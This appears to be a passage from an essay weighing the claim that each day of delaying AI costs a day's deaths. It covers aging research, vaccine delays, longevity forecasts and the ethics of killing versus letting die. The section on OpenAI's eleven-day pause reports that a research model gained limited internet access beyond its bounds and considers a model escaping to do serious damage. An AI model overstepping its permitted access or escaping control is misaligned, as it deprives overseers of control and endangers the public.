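The value of k can even be negative, because haste can cause accidents that delay the whole project. In Bostrom's fable, the king insists on another week of checks, and a miss on launch day would set the project back about four years, or 208 weeks. If the checks lower the chance of a miss by more than 1 in 208, about half a percentage point, they make the expected date of the dragon's death earlier.

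### One researcher, one donor, one company

Everything so far applies to a whole field stopping work. A single person or organization usually changes much less, because someone else may do the work if they don't (replaceability). Ascani advises anyone estimating the value of a research project to ask how many years would pass before another group did the same thing, and whether other projects would make it unnecessary. A scientist who makes a discovery in 2030 that a competitor would have made in 2032 brings that step forward by two years at most. The technology itself arrives two years sooner only if everything else was waiting for that step.

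De Grey has remarked that he saves 100,000 lives for every day he brings forward the defeat of aging. The arithmetic is correct, but he would have to work for much longer than a day to bring it forward by a day. If a field has 10,000 equally productive researchers whose work simply adds up, one researcher taking a day off sets the field back by one ten-thousandth of a day, or about nine seconds. With the illustrative values above and k at 0.5, this comes to 1.7 lives.

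That is still a startling loss from one day's holiday, and some readers will take it as a sign that the inputs are too generous. One problem is that days off do not all delay research by the same amount. There is no delay if colleagues cover for the missing person, or if the experiment they were waiting for takes until Thursday regardless. The delay is longer than nine seconds if that person was the only one who knew how to run the experiment. An average over all these cases may well be useful to someone choosing a career, but it does not show the effect of a particular day off.

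A company that leaves the field can delay the technology by at most its lead over its closest competitor. It might even speed up its rivals, if its engineers and computing contracts went to them.

Donors face the same problem, with money instead of working days. In his first essay, Ascani estimates that bringing longevity escape velocity forward by one year would save 36.5 million lives, based on 100,000 deaths from aging a day. He counts each life as about 1,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, because he assumes a constant one-in-1,000 risk of death each year, slightly higher than the risk Bostrom uses. A year's progress would then be worth 36.5 billion QALYs. To value a project, a donor multiplies this figure by the number of years the project is expected to bring the date forward.

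Ascani argues that donors can ignore the debate about how soon a cure will come, because none of the three factors depends on it. This holds reasonably well for lives and QALYs, although the death toll is rising, as he acknowledges. It is harder to accept for the number of years gained, because the further away a cure is, the more time there is for someone else to do the same work or for another discovery to make it pointless. He includes both possibilities in his own list of discounts, along with catastrophes that would destroy the results. He shows how to multiply the factors but doesn't estimate how much time any project would gain, and the answer depends almost entirely on that estimate.

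One of Ascani's discounts is for the possibility that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work, could make every current project on aging redundant. A commenter agreed and guessed that existing people had more to hope for from broad technological progress, for example through AI, than from biomedical research on aging. If so, the more confident someone is in the AI version of the death-toll argument, the less reason they have to think that a donation to a mouse laboratory will change the arrival date. Ascani answered that he expected biomedical research to succeed before AI could automate research, which was easier to believe in 2019 than now.

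The same commenter objected to counting a long life at 1,000 QALYs. Few people would give up a guaranteed life to 80 for a 10% chance of living to 10,000 and a 90% chance of dying at 20, although the gamble offers far more years on average. This objection lowers the value of each life saved without changing the number of lives saved.

The 2026 post goes further than Ascani and puts a dollar value on time. At 100,000 age-related deaths a day, slightly more than one person dies of aging every second. The Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, saves about one life for every $5,500. The author reasons that donating $5,500 to aging research would do as well if it brought the cure forward by one second. At that rate, a year costs $173.4 billion. The author thinks anybody should believe that $173.4 billion would bring the cure forward by at least a year, and concludes that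 they should also believe $5,500 would bring it forward by at least a second.

A commenter on *Should Effective Altruists Fund Aging Research?*, a forum post about the same calculation, complained that the price was an assumption and that the paper spent too little time on what a dollar achieves. This criticism seems right, though scaling down from a year to a second is less of a problem than it first appears. If money has diminishing returns, the first $5,500 achieves more than the average $5,500 of the $173.4 billion. Small donations may achieve nothing until they add up to a whole experiment, but in that case each has a small chance of being the one that completes it.

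The post gives no evidence that spending $173.4 billion would bring the technology a year sooner. It compares the sum with the nearly $48 billion a year that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends on medical research, and with the $24.5 billion that public and charitable funders worldwide spent on cancer research between 2016 and 2020. These comparisons show that $173.4 billion is a lot of money, about three and a half years of the NIH budget, but not how many years of waiting it would remove. It might remove none if the slowest step could not go any faster.

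The author allows for a price sixty times higher, $10.4 trillion for a year, and claims that aging research would still do as much good per dollar as bed nets. This assumes that each adult saved from aging gains 6,000 healthy years, while a child saved from malaria gains 100. But a cure for aging would also extend the child's life if it came in time. A child saved from malaria today is more likely than most people to live to see a cure, as Ascani points out, so some of those extra years should be credited to bed nets too.

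Estimates of this price differ widely. At $5,500 a second, the quarter of a billion dollars that de Grey wanted for the early stages of his program would buy twelve and a half hours. Hourglass Magazine's *Cost-effectiveness of aging research* (2018) starts from a method that the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt developed for problems of uncertain difficulty, instead of fixing a price in advance. If nobody knows whether a problem will take $1 billion or $100 billion to solve, a donor can still ask how likely the next dollar is to be the one that solves it.

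### When the treatment already exists

The effect of a delay is much easier to estimate when people are waiting only for permission or supplies. Pfizer and BioNTech asked the US Food and Drug Administration to authorize their COVID-19 vaccine on November 20, 2020, after a large trial had found it about 95% effective. The agency authorized it on December 11, three weeks later and nine days after Britain. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million reported COVID deaths in the year from December 8, 2020, or 19.8 million if unreported ones are included. The lower figure averages about 39,000 a day.

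This case involves much less guesswork. The trial had shown that the vaccine worked, so q was close to 1. Hospitals were counting deaths from the disease, and there was no distant arrival date that other events could affect. An existing product might have saved each person who died of COVID that winter while waiting for a dose. Yudkowsky once cited an estimate of at least 20,000 casualties from slow drug approval, which is a delay of this kind.

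Yet k was probably below 1 even for the vaccine. Pfizer was making doses while the agency studied the trial, so fewer would have been ready if the agency had decided earlier. The first people in line would have been vaccinated up to three weeks sooner, but the timing for the last people depended largely on how fast the factories could make doses. The delay therefore lost less than three weeks of full protection, for the same reason that a ten-year rollout that starts late but finishes on schedule loses only half a year.

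Late vaccine supplies did more harm in poor countries. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccination would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each country had reached the 20% coverage target of COVAX, the international program for sharing vaccines.

A pause just before the launch of a finished superintelligence would be somewhat like the vaccine review. Bostrom's model assumes that the risk of death falls as soon as a launch succeeds, so each day of waiting adds a full day's deaths and k is 1. That is a fair simplification if humanity as a whole holds back a machine that already works. Even then, the machine would have to produce its cures and doctors would have to deliver them, whereas Pfizer already had boxes of vaccine in its freezers. The assumption is much less safe for research that is still under way.

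### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). About 1.9 million people died worldwide in those eleven days, at 170,000 a day. Taken literally, the slogan that every day of delay causes a day's worth of deaths implies that the pause caused all of them.

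None of the models OpenAI switched off was about to save anyone who died that September. The pause could cause deaths only by delaying a future cure, so that some people die just before it becomes available. Nobody knows whether it will delay one. The pause covered one company's most capable models, other developers were free to continue, and OpenAI may have made up some of the lost time afterward.

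If the pause delayed the technology's arrival by one day instead of eleven, and if two-thirds of deaths were preventable with a 30% chance of success, the formula gives an expected loss of 34,000 lives. For a delay of one hour, it gives about 1,400. An accelerationist can fairly say that 1,400 lives still matter and that a company should have a good reason before risking them. But no one can tell whether the pause delayed the arrival by a day, an hour, or not at all.

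If OpenAI had carried on, a model might also have escaped and done serious damage, which could have led governments to shut down frontier training for years. Three years is about 1,100 days, so lowering the chance of a three-year shutdown by one percentage point avoids eleven days of delay on average. If the pause lowered the chance by that much, it would have caused no net delay in expectation, even if all eleven days of the pause had delayed the technology's arrival.

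## How likely a cure for aging is, and how fast it would reach people

A day of delay leads to more deaths only if the technology would have worked, and forecasts about that differ widely. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expects medicine to start extending life faster than people age by the early 2030s. S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, thinks radical life extension is implausible this century unless someone finds a way to slow aging itself. Kurzweil expects someone to find one soon with the help of AI.

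### Repair and escape velocity

De Grey favors repairing the damage of aging partly because he thinks the alternatives are weak. In *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, de Grey (2006) considers two of them. Using antioxidants means attacking one process of aging in the hope that it drives all the others, but he sees no evidence that any single process dominates. Drugs that imitate hunger would trigger a response that makes yeast, worms, flies and rodents live longer, but hunger seems to add roughly the same six months to a year in every species, which is a lot for a mouse and very little for a human.

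He considers repair more promising because the body tolerates considerable damage before it falls ill. He estimates that therapies that halve each kind of damage would give about 30 extra healthy years to people who otherwise had about 25 years left. Researchers would have those 30 years to improve the therapies, and the same people could then receive better treatment while their bodies were still middle-aged.

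If this cycle never stopped, they would never grow old. This requires adding at least one year of healthy life for every year that passes, a pace de Grey calls longevity escape velocity. People would still die of other causes, but he estimates they would live more than 1,000 years on average.

De Grey's moral case relies on the later rounds of treatment as well as the first. He concedes that if 30 years were all anyone could expect, there might be a serious argument for spending the money on people in poor countries who die of treatable diseases. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) finds support in a remark by Leon Kass, a bioethicist who opposes life extension. When the biologist David Sinclair tried to calm fears by saying that medicine could lengthen life by only about 30%, Kass replied that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones.

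Kurzweil predicts in his 2024 book that humans will reach escape velocity by 2030, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). He gives a range of 2029 to 2035 in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, and Ynetnews reported in July 2026 that he expected it around 2032. His predictions depend on AI speeding up drug discovery and simulating biology.

### AI and the compressed century

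In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast about AI and medicine. He imagined AI doing a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and inventing methods, instead of just analyzing data. He thought this could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that this timeline depended on powerful AI arriving first.

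Amodei has since repeated the forecast several times. He told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that AI might help prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan, and in September 2026 he wrote that it could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026). In November 2026, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade." Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, found this the most compelling justification for Anthropic's approach so far. In another video, quoted in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* by Torres (2026), Amodei sounded less certain and said it might take five, ten or fifteen years.

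Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and founded the drug company Isomorphic Labs, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, maybe in the next decade or so.

These people know what their systems can do, but they are also selling shares in their companies. Amodei made his boldest medical claim in a 2026 sales pitch to investors. In 2024, he had written that AI companies that talk about the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists", and gave this as one reason Anthropic had said so little about them.

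### What the death records show

Olshansky and his colleagues published the main case against such forecasts in *Nature Aging* in 2024. Life expectancy in rich countries had risen by about three years per decade for most of the twentieth century. To see whether that pace had continued, the researchers examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and eight of the longest-lived countries, including Japan, Sweden and Spain. Progress had slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Human Lifespan Might Be About to Hit a Ceiling, Experts Say* reports that the typical gain fell from about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 to 1.5 in the 2010s.

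The team also expects only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in Hong Kong in 2019 to reach 100, even though its population lives longest. If radical life extension had continued, about 20% of Japanese women would live past 120 and 6% would live to 150. Jeanne Calment, the longest-lived person on record, died at 122. Olshansky said he hoped readers would see for themselves that the scenario was ridiculous.

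These figures can also be used to check a claim by Kurzweil. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026), he says that research already gives people back about four months of life for each year they live. A gain of 1.5 years per decade is less than two months a year, which is about half of what he claims and less than a sixth of what escape velocity requires.

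José Andrade and colleagues forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live. In the first part of the twentieth century, each year's newborns could expect to live about five and a half months longer than those of the year before. For the later generations, the gain falls to between two and a half and three and a half months, and none of them is forecast to live to 100 on average. The Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025) explains that the earlier gains came largely from saving infants and small children, few of whom now die in these countries. All six of the team's forecasting methods showed a slowdown, but they all extrapolate from past death rates.

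The other study gives more reason for hope. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, examined 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. The average yearly gain in life expectancy roughly halved, to 55 days for men and 35 for women, but in the regions with the highest life expectancy it stayed close to two and a half months for men and one and a half for women. If people were nearing a biological limit, gains should have slowed first in those leading regions, yet most of the slowdown happened in regions that were already behind.

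One weakness of this finding is that the group of leading regions changes over time. Gains slowed in the regions that led in the 1990s, and other regions overtook them. Western inner London rose from 132nd to first in male life expectancy between 2005 and 2019, perhaps partly because healthy, well-paid people moved in. Even taken at face value, the finding puts the leading regions' gains in life expectancy far below twelve months a year.

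The strongest reply to Olshansky comes from the biologist William Mair. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), Mair agrees that medicine did not slow aging between 1990 and 2019, but adds that nobody had put any strategy for slowing it into practice. Past death rates therefore can't show whether such a strategy would work. Olshansky largely agrees. In University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, he calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on aging. His data are strong evidence against the view that ordinary medical progress will reach escape velocity, but much weaker evidence against de Grey, who never held that view.

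### Why curing a disease adds so little

Olshansky compares medicine for old people to a game of Whac-a-Mole, in which each mole is a disease and more of them pop up the longer a person lives. Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the effect is. Among adults, the mortality hazard doubles with roughly every eight years of age. If a disease causes a share c of deaths at every age, curing it multiplies the hazard by 1 − c. People then reach any given level of risk later than before, by

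8 × log₂(1 / (1 − c)) years.

An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Ischaemic heart disease causes 16% of deaths, so curing it would delay the rise in risk by about two years. Slowing aging would lengthen the doubling time instead. If everyone aged 10% more slowly from the age of 30, the aging that now happens between 30 and 80 would take almost 56 years instead of 50.

| Change | Age at which people would face the risk of today's 80-year-olds |
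|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease disappears | 82 |
| Heart disease, cancer, dementia and suicide all disappear | 85 |
| Half of all deaths at every age disappear | 88 |
| Aging slows by 10% from age 30 | 86 |
| Aging slows by 25% from age 30 | 97 |
| Aging slows by 50% from age 30 | 130 |

The second row roughly matches what Amodei promised investors, with suicide standing in for mental illness. Cancer causes about one death in six, so the four causes together account for about 37% of deaths. If he is completely right about all four, people would gain about as much as they would from aging 10% more slowly. The model is crude, since each cause's share of deaths varies with age, but more exact figures would not close the gap between 85 and 130.

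Preventing a death can add very different numbers of years to a life, which matters for the death-toll argument. Ischaemic heart disease killed about 26,000 people a day in 2023, and a cure would at first prevent roughly that many deaths a day. In this model, though, the people saved would live only another 12 or 13 years on average before dying of something else. De Grey's estimate of 1,000-year lives applies only to a cure for aging, so someone who cites Amodei's four diseases as evidence for the technology can't also count each prevented death as adding centuries of life.

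### The state of the science

Researchers have repeatedly changed how fast animals age. In the experiment that launched the field, silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan (*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, 2025). Results in mice are smaller. Scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported in 2025 that combining rapamycin, which transplant patients take, with the cancer drug trametinib lengthened the lives of mice by about 30%. The same percentage would give humans more than 20 extra years, but de Grey's point about hunger suggests that a treatment that adds months to a mouse's life may add only months to a person's.

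The most ambitious approach is partial reprogramming, which switches on a few genes that make adult cells behave more like young ones, then stops before the cells lose their specialized identity. Researchers at the company Rejuvenate Bio tried it on mice 124 weeks old, which is very old for a mouse. The treated mice typically lived about 18 more weeks, compared with 9 for the untreated ones, a gain of only about two months.

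Tests in humans have barely begun. In January 2026 the company Life Biosciences announced that US regulators had cleared it to try partial reprogramming on patients with optic nerve damage. The eye is small and easy to observe, but a trial there would reveal little about treating a whole body. The cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks, who co-wrote *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), doubts that anyone could reprogram the whole body without serious side effects. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*, which defends the prospect of radical life extension against Olshansky, concedes that no treatment aimed at aging itself is yet in wide use.

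Drugs designed with AI are further along, though they target particular diseases. Sidley (2026), in *Cossed Wires*, praises Insilico Medicine's treatment for pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 milliliters more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 milliliters less. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug saves lives. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) titled their September assessment for Axios *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

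### An old forecast

In a note to the dragon fable, Bostrom cites a straw poll at a congress of gerontologists, which de Grey reported in 2004. Most participants thought it probable or "not improbable" that scientists would achieve "comprehensive functional rejuvenation" of middle-aged mice within 10 to 20 years, a forecast that is now old enough to check.

The 20 years ended in 2024, and nobody has done it. Scientists can make mice live longer and restore some functions in old ones, but they can't make a middle-aged mouse young again in every important respect.

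The poll was a weak prediction, since someone who thought there was a 20% chance could honestly have called it "not improbable". De Grey's own forecasts were more specific. In 2006 he thought the therapies might work in mice in as little as a decade, and he gave a 50% chance of a first version for humans by about 2031. Both forecasts depended on adequate funding, which he says never came. That condition makes it hard to count the mouse forecast as a failure, but it also means neither forecast is much evidence that he can predict the date.

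De Grey acknowledged in a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound that, unlike him, most experts on the biology of aging did not expect aging to be postponed by much within the lifetime of people then alive. But experts have sometimes been too pessimistic. As Bonnet and colleagues recount, many people in the 1960s thought that death rates had little further to fall because medicine had nearly eliminated infectious disease in rich countries. Death rates from heart disease and stroke then dropped steeply.

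### From a discovery to a patient

AI has sped up some of the work of making a drug. *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that Claude helped scientists shrink the components of a cancer therapy by 70%. A review in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*, summarized in *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026), suggests that AI could help find volunteers for trials and identify sooner which treatments deserve further testing. The review recommends that people validate these tools before trusting the promised savings.

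A new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). If finding a drug takes another five years and AI cut that to six months, the total would fall from twelve years to seven and a half. Even an instant discovery would leave seven years of testing, so a cure would have to enter human trials by the end of 2029 to reach patients within ten years of Amodei's video. Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November 2026 but has yet to begin a human trial.

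The article concludes that curing humanity's ills in under a decade is impossible. This goes too far, because seven years is typical of today's drugs rather than a fixed minimum. Amodei argued in 2024 that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so it takes many patients and a long time to tell the benefit from chance. Suppose a treatment halved the death rate of 70-year-olds, about 2% of whom die each year. In a trial with 10,000 of them taking it and 10,000 taking a placebo, about 100 people in the first group and 200 in the second would die within a year, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

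Researchers could quickly show that a powerful treatment works in old people. They would need much longer to find out whether it causes cancer fifteen years later, a serious worry with treatments that make old cells behave like young ones. Regulators might accept that risk for a dying patient of 85 but not for a healthy 40-year-old. The first approved use could therefore come many years before the treatment reaches the people with the most years to gain.

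Manufacture and delivery also take time. From 1996, combination drug therapy turned HIV from a usually fatal illness into a manageable one in rich countries. According to the World Health Organization, only about 400,000 of the six million people in poorer countries who urgently needed the drugs were receiving them at the end of 2003. Those drugs were pills that manufacturers already knew how to make, whereas De Grey's program includes stem cells and changes to people's genes, which doctors would have to provide repeatedly. Even in Europe, Bonnet and colleagues note, advances against heart disease spread rapidly in eastern Germany only after the Berlin Wall fell, decades after people in the West had begun to benefit.

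Superintelligence might shorten all of these steps by running factories or simulating trials, but people would still have to build the factories and trust the simulations. If the average person had to wait 15 years between the discovery of a cure and the first dose, about 950 million people would die in the meantime at the 2026 rate, even without a pause. Shortening trials and delivery by a year would save as many of them as making the discovery a year earlier, without the risks of building superintelligence sooner.

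### Can an unproven cure cost lives?

Critics of Amodei's claims doubt that such cures should count at all. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, Marcus (2026) calls the promise to cure mental illness within a decade "absolute fantasy" and compares Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos sold blood tests that did not work. He also points out that cancer is more than one disease. Applied to the death-toll argument, this criticism implies that accelerationists should not attribute 170,000 deaths a day to a pause, because the cures it would delay may never exist.

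The uncertainty of a cure for aging is a sound objection to the death-toll slogan, which treats the cure as certain, but it doesn't show that the expected loss of life from delay is zero. People buy insurance against fires that will probably never happen, and governments fund medical research without knowing whether it will succeed. Anyone who gives an uncertain cure no weight is in effect setting its probability at zero, which is a very confident forecast.

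Defenders of the argument can therefore reply that uncertain benefits should count in proportion to their probability, but they then have to defend a probability. Someone might give a 70% chance that AI becomes capable enough, a 50% chance that it then finds a cure for aging, and an 80% chance that the cure passes its trials and reaches most people. The combined chance is 28%, which is low even though each figure sounds fairly optimistic, and reasonable people could disagree about all three. If two-thirds of the 2026 death toll were preventable, a day's delay would mean about 1,200 expected deaths at a 1% chance of success and 58,000 at a 50% chance. The reply shows that these deaths should be counted, but not which estimate is closer to the truth.

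Defenders point out that nobody has seen an AI catastrophe either, so if critics can dismiss a cure as speculative, accelerationists can dismiss extinction on the same grounds. The same standard should apply to both claims, but that doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely. An AI could be capable of killing everyone but not of curing aging, which would require clinical trials. It could also cure aging without harming anyone. The two probabilities therefore have to be estimated separately, and so far most of the evidence for both is expert judgment and extrapolation from weaker systems.

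Amodei wrote in 2024 that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be. An accelerationist who cites his forecast of cures should explain why his warnings deserve less weight.

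## Whether those who delay are responsible for the deaths

De Grey holds people responsible for deaths they could have prevented by starting work decades earlier. In his essay for Cato Unbound, he points out that courts punish a murderer who sets a booby trap as severely as one who fires a gun, even though the trap may take much longer to kill. He infers that the length of the wait is morally irrelevant. He applies the same reasoning to saving lives because, in his view, "action and inaction are morally indistinguishable", and concludes that failing to fight aging today leads to more deaths.

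The comparison supports his claim about time but not his claim about inaction, since both murderers did something to their victims. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued about the separate question of whether letting someone die is as bad as killing them.

### Killing and letting die

James Rachels supports de Grey's view in *Killing and Starving to Death*, where he argues that people who could give to famine relief and don't are letting others die, and that this is just as bad as killing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes his best-known argument. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Smith killed and Jones only let die, yet Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concludes that killing is no worse in itself than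 letting die.

Warren Quinn replied that killing takes a stronger justification than letting die. Smith and Jones had no justification at all, so their behavior can be equally bad even if Quinn is right. A better test involves someone with a good reason, such as the mountain rescuer Woollard describes in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. The rescuer is driving two badly injured men to hospital and sees a third man, Charlie, in the path of a rolling boulder. The two men would die if the rescuer stopped to help Charlie, and most people think the rescuer may drive on. But if the boulder were blocking the road, most people think the rescuer may not push it onto Charlie to get through, even though one man dies and two live in both cases.

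People who ask for a pause in AI resemble the rescuer more than they resemble Jones, because their reason is to protect everyone from a catastrophe. That reason may be a bad one, but anyone who holds them responsible for the deaths has to address it.

De Grey's rule also has implications he would not want. Philippa Foot observed that hardly anyone thinks withholding money meant for Oxfam is as bad as murdering someone to pay for a winter coat. If action and inaction were equivalent, the two would be equally bad, and a donor who funded a mouse study instead of buying bed nets would be killing children.

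Still, the distinction has uncomfortable results. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than the entire life of the additional person who dies. Anyone who shares this doubt will care less about who caused the deaths during a delay and more about how many people die.

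### Preventing a rescue

A ban on a life-saving technology doesn't fit well under either killing or letting die. The government doesn't give anyone heart disease, but it does more than stand by, because it stops other people from helping. Philosophers discuss this using cases in which someone removes a barrier that would have prevented a death.

In McMahan's main example, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net underneath. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, the firefighter only lets the jumper die. McMahan argues that withdrawing aid counts as letting die when the person who withdraws it also provided it and the aid either needs more work from that person or has not yet begun to operate.

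Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, treats preventing a rescue as a separate category. He thinks it is a way of doing harm but is morally on a par with letting someone die, and that it is worse if the means of rescue belong to somebody else. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place it between letting die and killing. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely standing by, and still more to avoid killing.

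These accounts give different answers for the people whom the death-toll argument accuses:

- A funder who declines to support research on aging lets people die, at most. Even canceling a donation makes little difference. McMahan imagines someone who learns that an accountant is about to give a tenth of their income to a starving village, and phones to stop it. He counts this as letting the villagers die, although the caller did something.
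- A company that pauses its own research withdraws aid that it was providing, that needs more work, and that has not yet helped anyone. By McMahan's test this is also letting die. If rivals carry on and produce the cure on the same date, the company has not even done that.
- A regulator who forbids the research stops other people from using their own computers, staff and money. This is much closer to preventing a rescue, and on Hanser's view the fact that the resources belong to others makes it worse.

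So the accusation is strongest against a regulator. But owning the means of rescue doesn't entitle anyone to endanger bystanders. Frances Kamm describes a driver taking five people to hospital for an antivenom they need within hours. One healthy person is blocking the road, and the driver may not run that person over. A police officer who stopped the driver from doing so would prevent the rescue of five people, but hardly anyone would blame the officer. Whether a regulator does wrong by stopping AI research therefore depends on how much danger the research creates for everyone else, which premise 5 covers.

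Preventing a rescue also requires that a rescue was on its way, as it is when someone withholds an approved vaccine. A pause in AI research in 2026 takes away a chance that some people, whom nobody can identify, will be saved decades later. That can still be a serious harm, as blocking a promising drug trial can be, but it is a weaker accusation than preventing a rescue.

The distinction between killing and letting die creates a problem for accelerationists too. If a company launched a superintelligence that killed everyone, the company would have killed them, whatever it intended. It could not defend itself by saying that a competitor was about to do the same. In a case by Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin shoots a man who would otherwise have been shot by a second assassin, and the first assassin is still the killer. By contrast, people who die of heart disease during a pause die because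 nobody saved them or because somebody prevented a rescue.

Anyone who thinks killing is harder to justify than letting people die should give deaths from a failed launch more weight than the same number of deaths during a pause, while anyone who agrees with Rachels should weigh them equally. Neither view gives more weight to deaths during a pause.

### Does "murder" fit?

Andreessen says that preventing a life-saving AI from existing is a form of murder. Murder normally means an unlawful killing by someone who intends death or serious injury, or at least shows extreme disregard for life. People who support a pause for safety don't want anyone to die of cancer, and the pause would work just as well if nobody died of it.

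Deliberately letting a child drown to inherit a fortune could be as wicked as murder, so intention alone doesn't settle the matter. Woollard imagines a man who takes his own net from under a falling person because he doesn't want the heat to damage its expensive frame. She expects many people to call this murder, even though she counts it as letting die. "Murder" might also fit an official who withheld a working cure from dying patients to avoid paperwork, but it doesn't fit someone who delays an unproven technology because they believe it could kill the same patients.

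Part of the accusation's force comes from its wording. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one plan as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same plan as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. "Every day of delay costs 170,000 lives" presents a pause as a loss, measured against a future in which the cure arrives on schedule. "Every day sooner would save 170,000 lives" presents the same difference as a gain, without suggesting that anyone is a murderer.

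### What a death takes away

In the daily death toll, a death at 90 counts the same as a death at 9. Most people regard the child's death as worse, usually because the child loses more years. A cure for aging complicates this, because a 90-year-old who received it might have as many years ahead as the child.

Consider an 85-year-old and a 20-year-old who both face a five-year delay. With the yearly risk of death doubling every eight years from 2% at age 70, the 85-year-old has a 37% chance of dying during the delay. The 20-year-old's chance is about 0.35% at Bostrom's rate for healthy young adults. If the cure is certain to work when it arrives, the delay costs them the following:

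| Way of counting | Loss if the 85-year-old dies | Loss if the 20-year-old dies | Expected loss at 85 | Expected loss at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.0035 |
| Years of life, if people still age | 7 | 60 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Years of life, if aging stops | 1,400 | 1,400 | 515 | 4.9 |
| Years missing from a full life of 70 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Years weighted by psychological connection, if aging stops | 70 | 70 | 26 | 0.2 |

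If medicine only cures whatever disease a person has, counting years instead of deaths makes an 85-year-old's death matter much less than a young person's. But the 85-year-old is about a hundred times as likely to die during the delay, which more than makes up for the fewer years lost. If aging stops, each would lose 1,400 years by dying, so nearly all of the expected loss falls on the 85-year-old.

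The result reverses if years after 70 count for nothing. That assumption resembles the fair innings view, which the philosopher John Harris discussed in 1985 and the health economist Alan Williams developed in 1997. On this view, everyone deserves roughly a normal lifespan, and people who would otherwise fall short should have priority for medical care. Bostrom distinguishes it from what he calls the "full cup" view, on which life after about 70 adds little value for the person living it.

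The difference between the fair innings and full cup views matters once a cure exists. If people then normally lived to 500, someone who died just before the cure arrived would have had far less than a fair share of life, whether they died at 20 or 85. On the full cup view, a person of 85 loses little by dying, however long others live. Bostrom acknowledges that this view would favor a significantly later launch of superintelligence, because the old would have little to gain from it and the young could lose most of a normal life.

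He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the conditions that usually come with age, such as pain, loneliness and failing abilities. A cure that restored youthful health would remove many of those conditions. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those still alive a year later were even less willing to give up time.

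The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, even in poor health. It is weaker evidence about fairness, since the patients weren't deciding whether they or a 20-year-old should have the time. However, survey answers support Bostrom's point about health. In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 64% of respondents would choose a shorter life without decline over a longer one with frailty, but 61% would stop their biological age at a particular year.

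Bostrom also tests the idea that people have a weaker claim to treatment the more years they have already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old has lived fewer years so far, but both will have lived 30 when the disease kills them, and Bostrom thinks the child's claim is no stronger.

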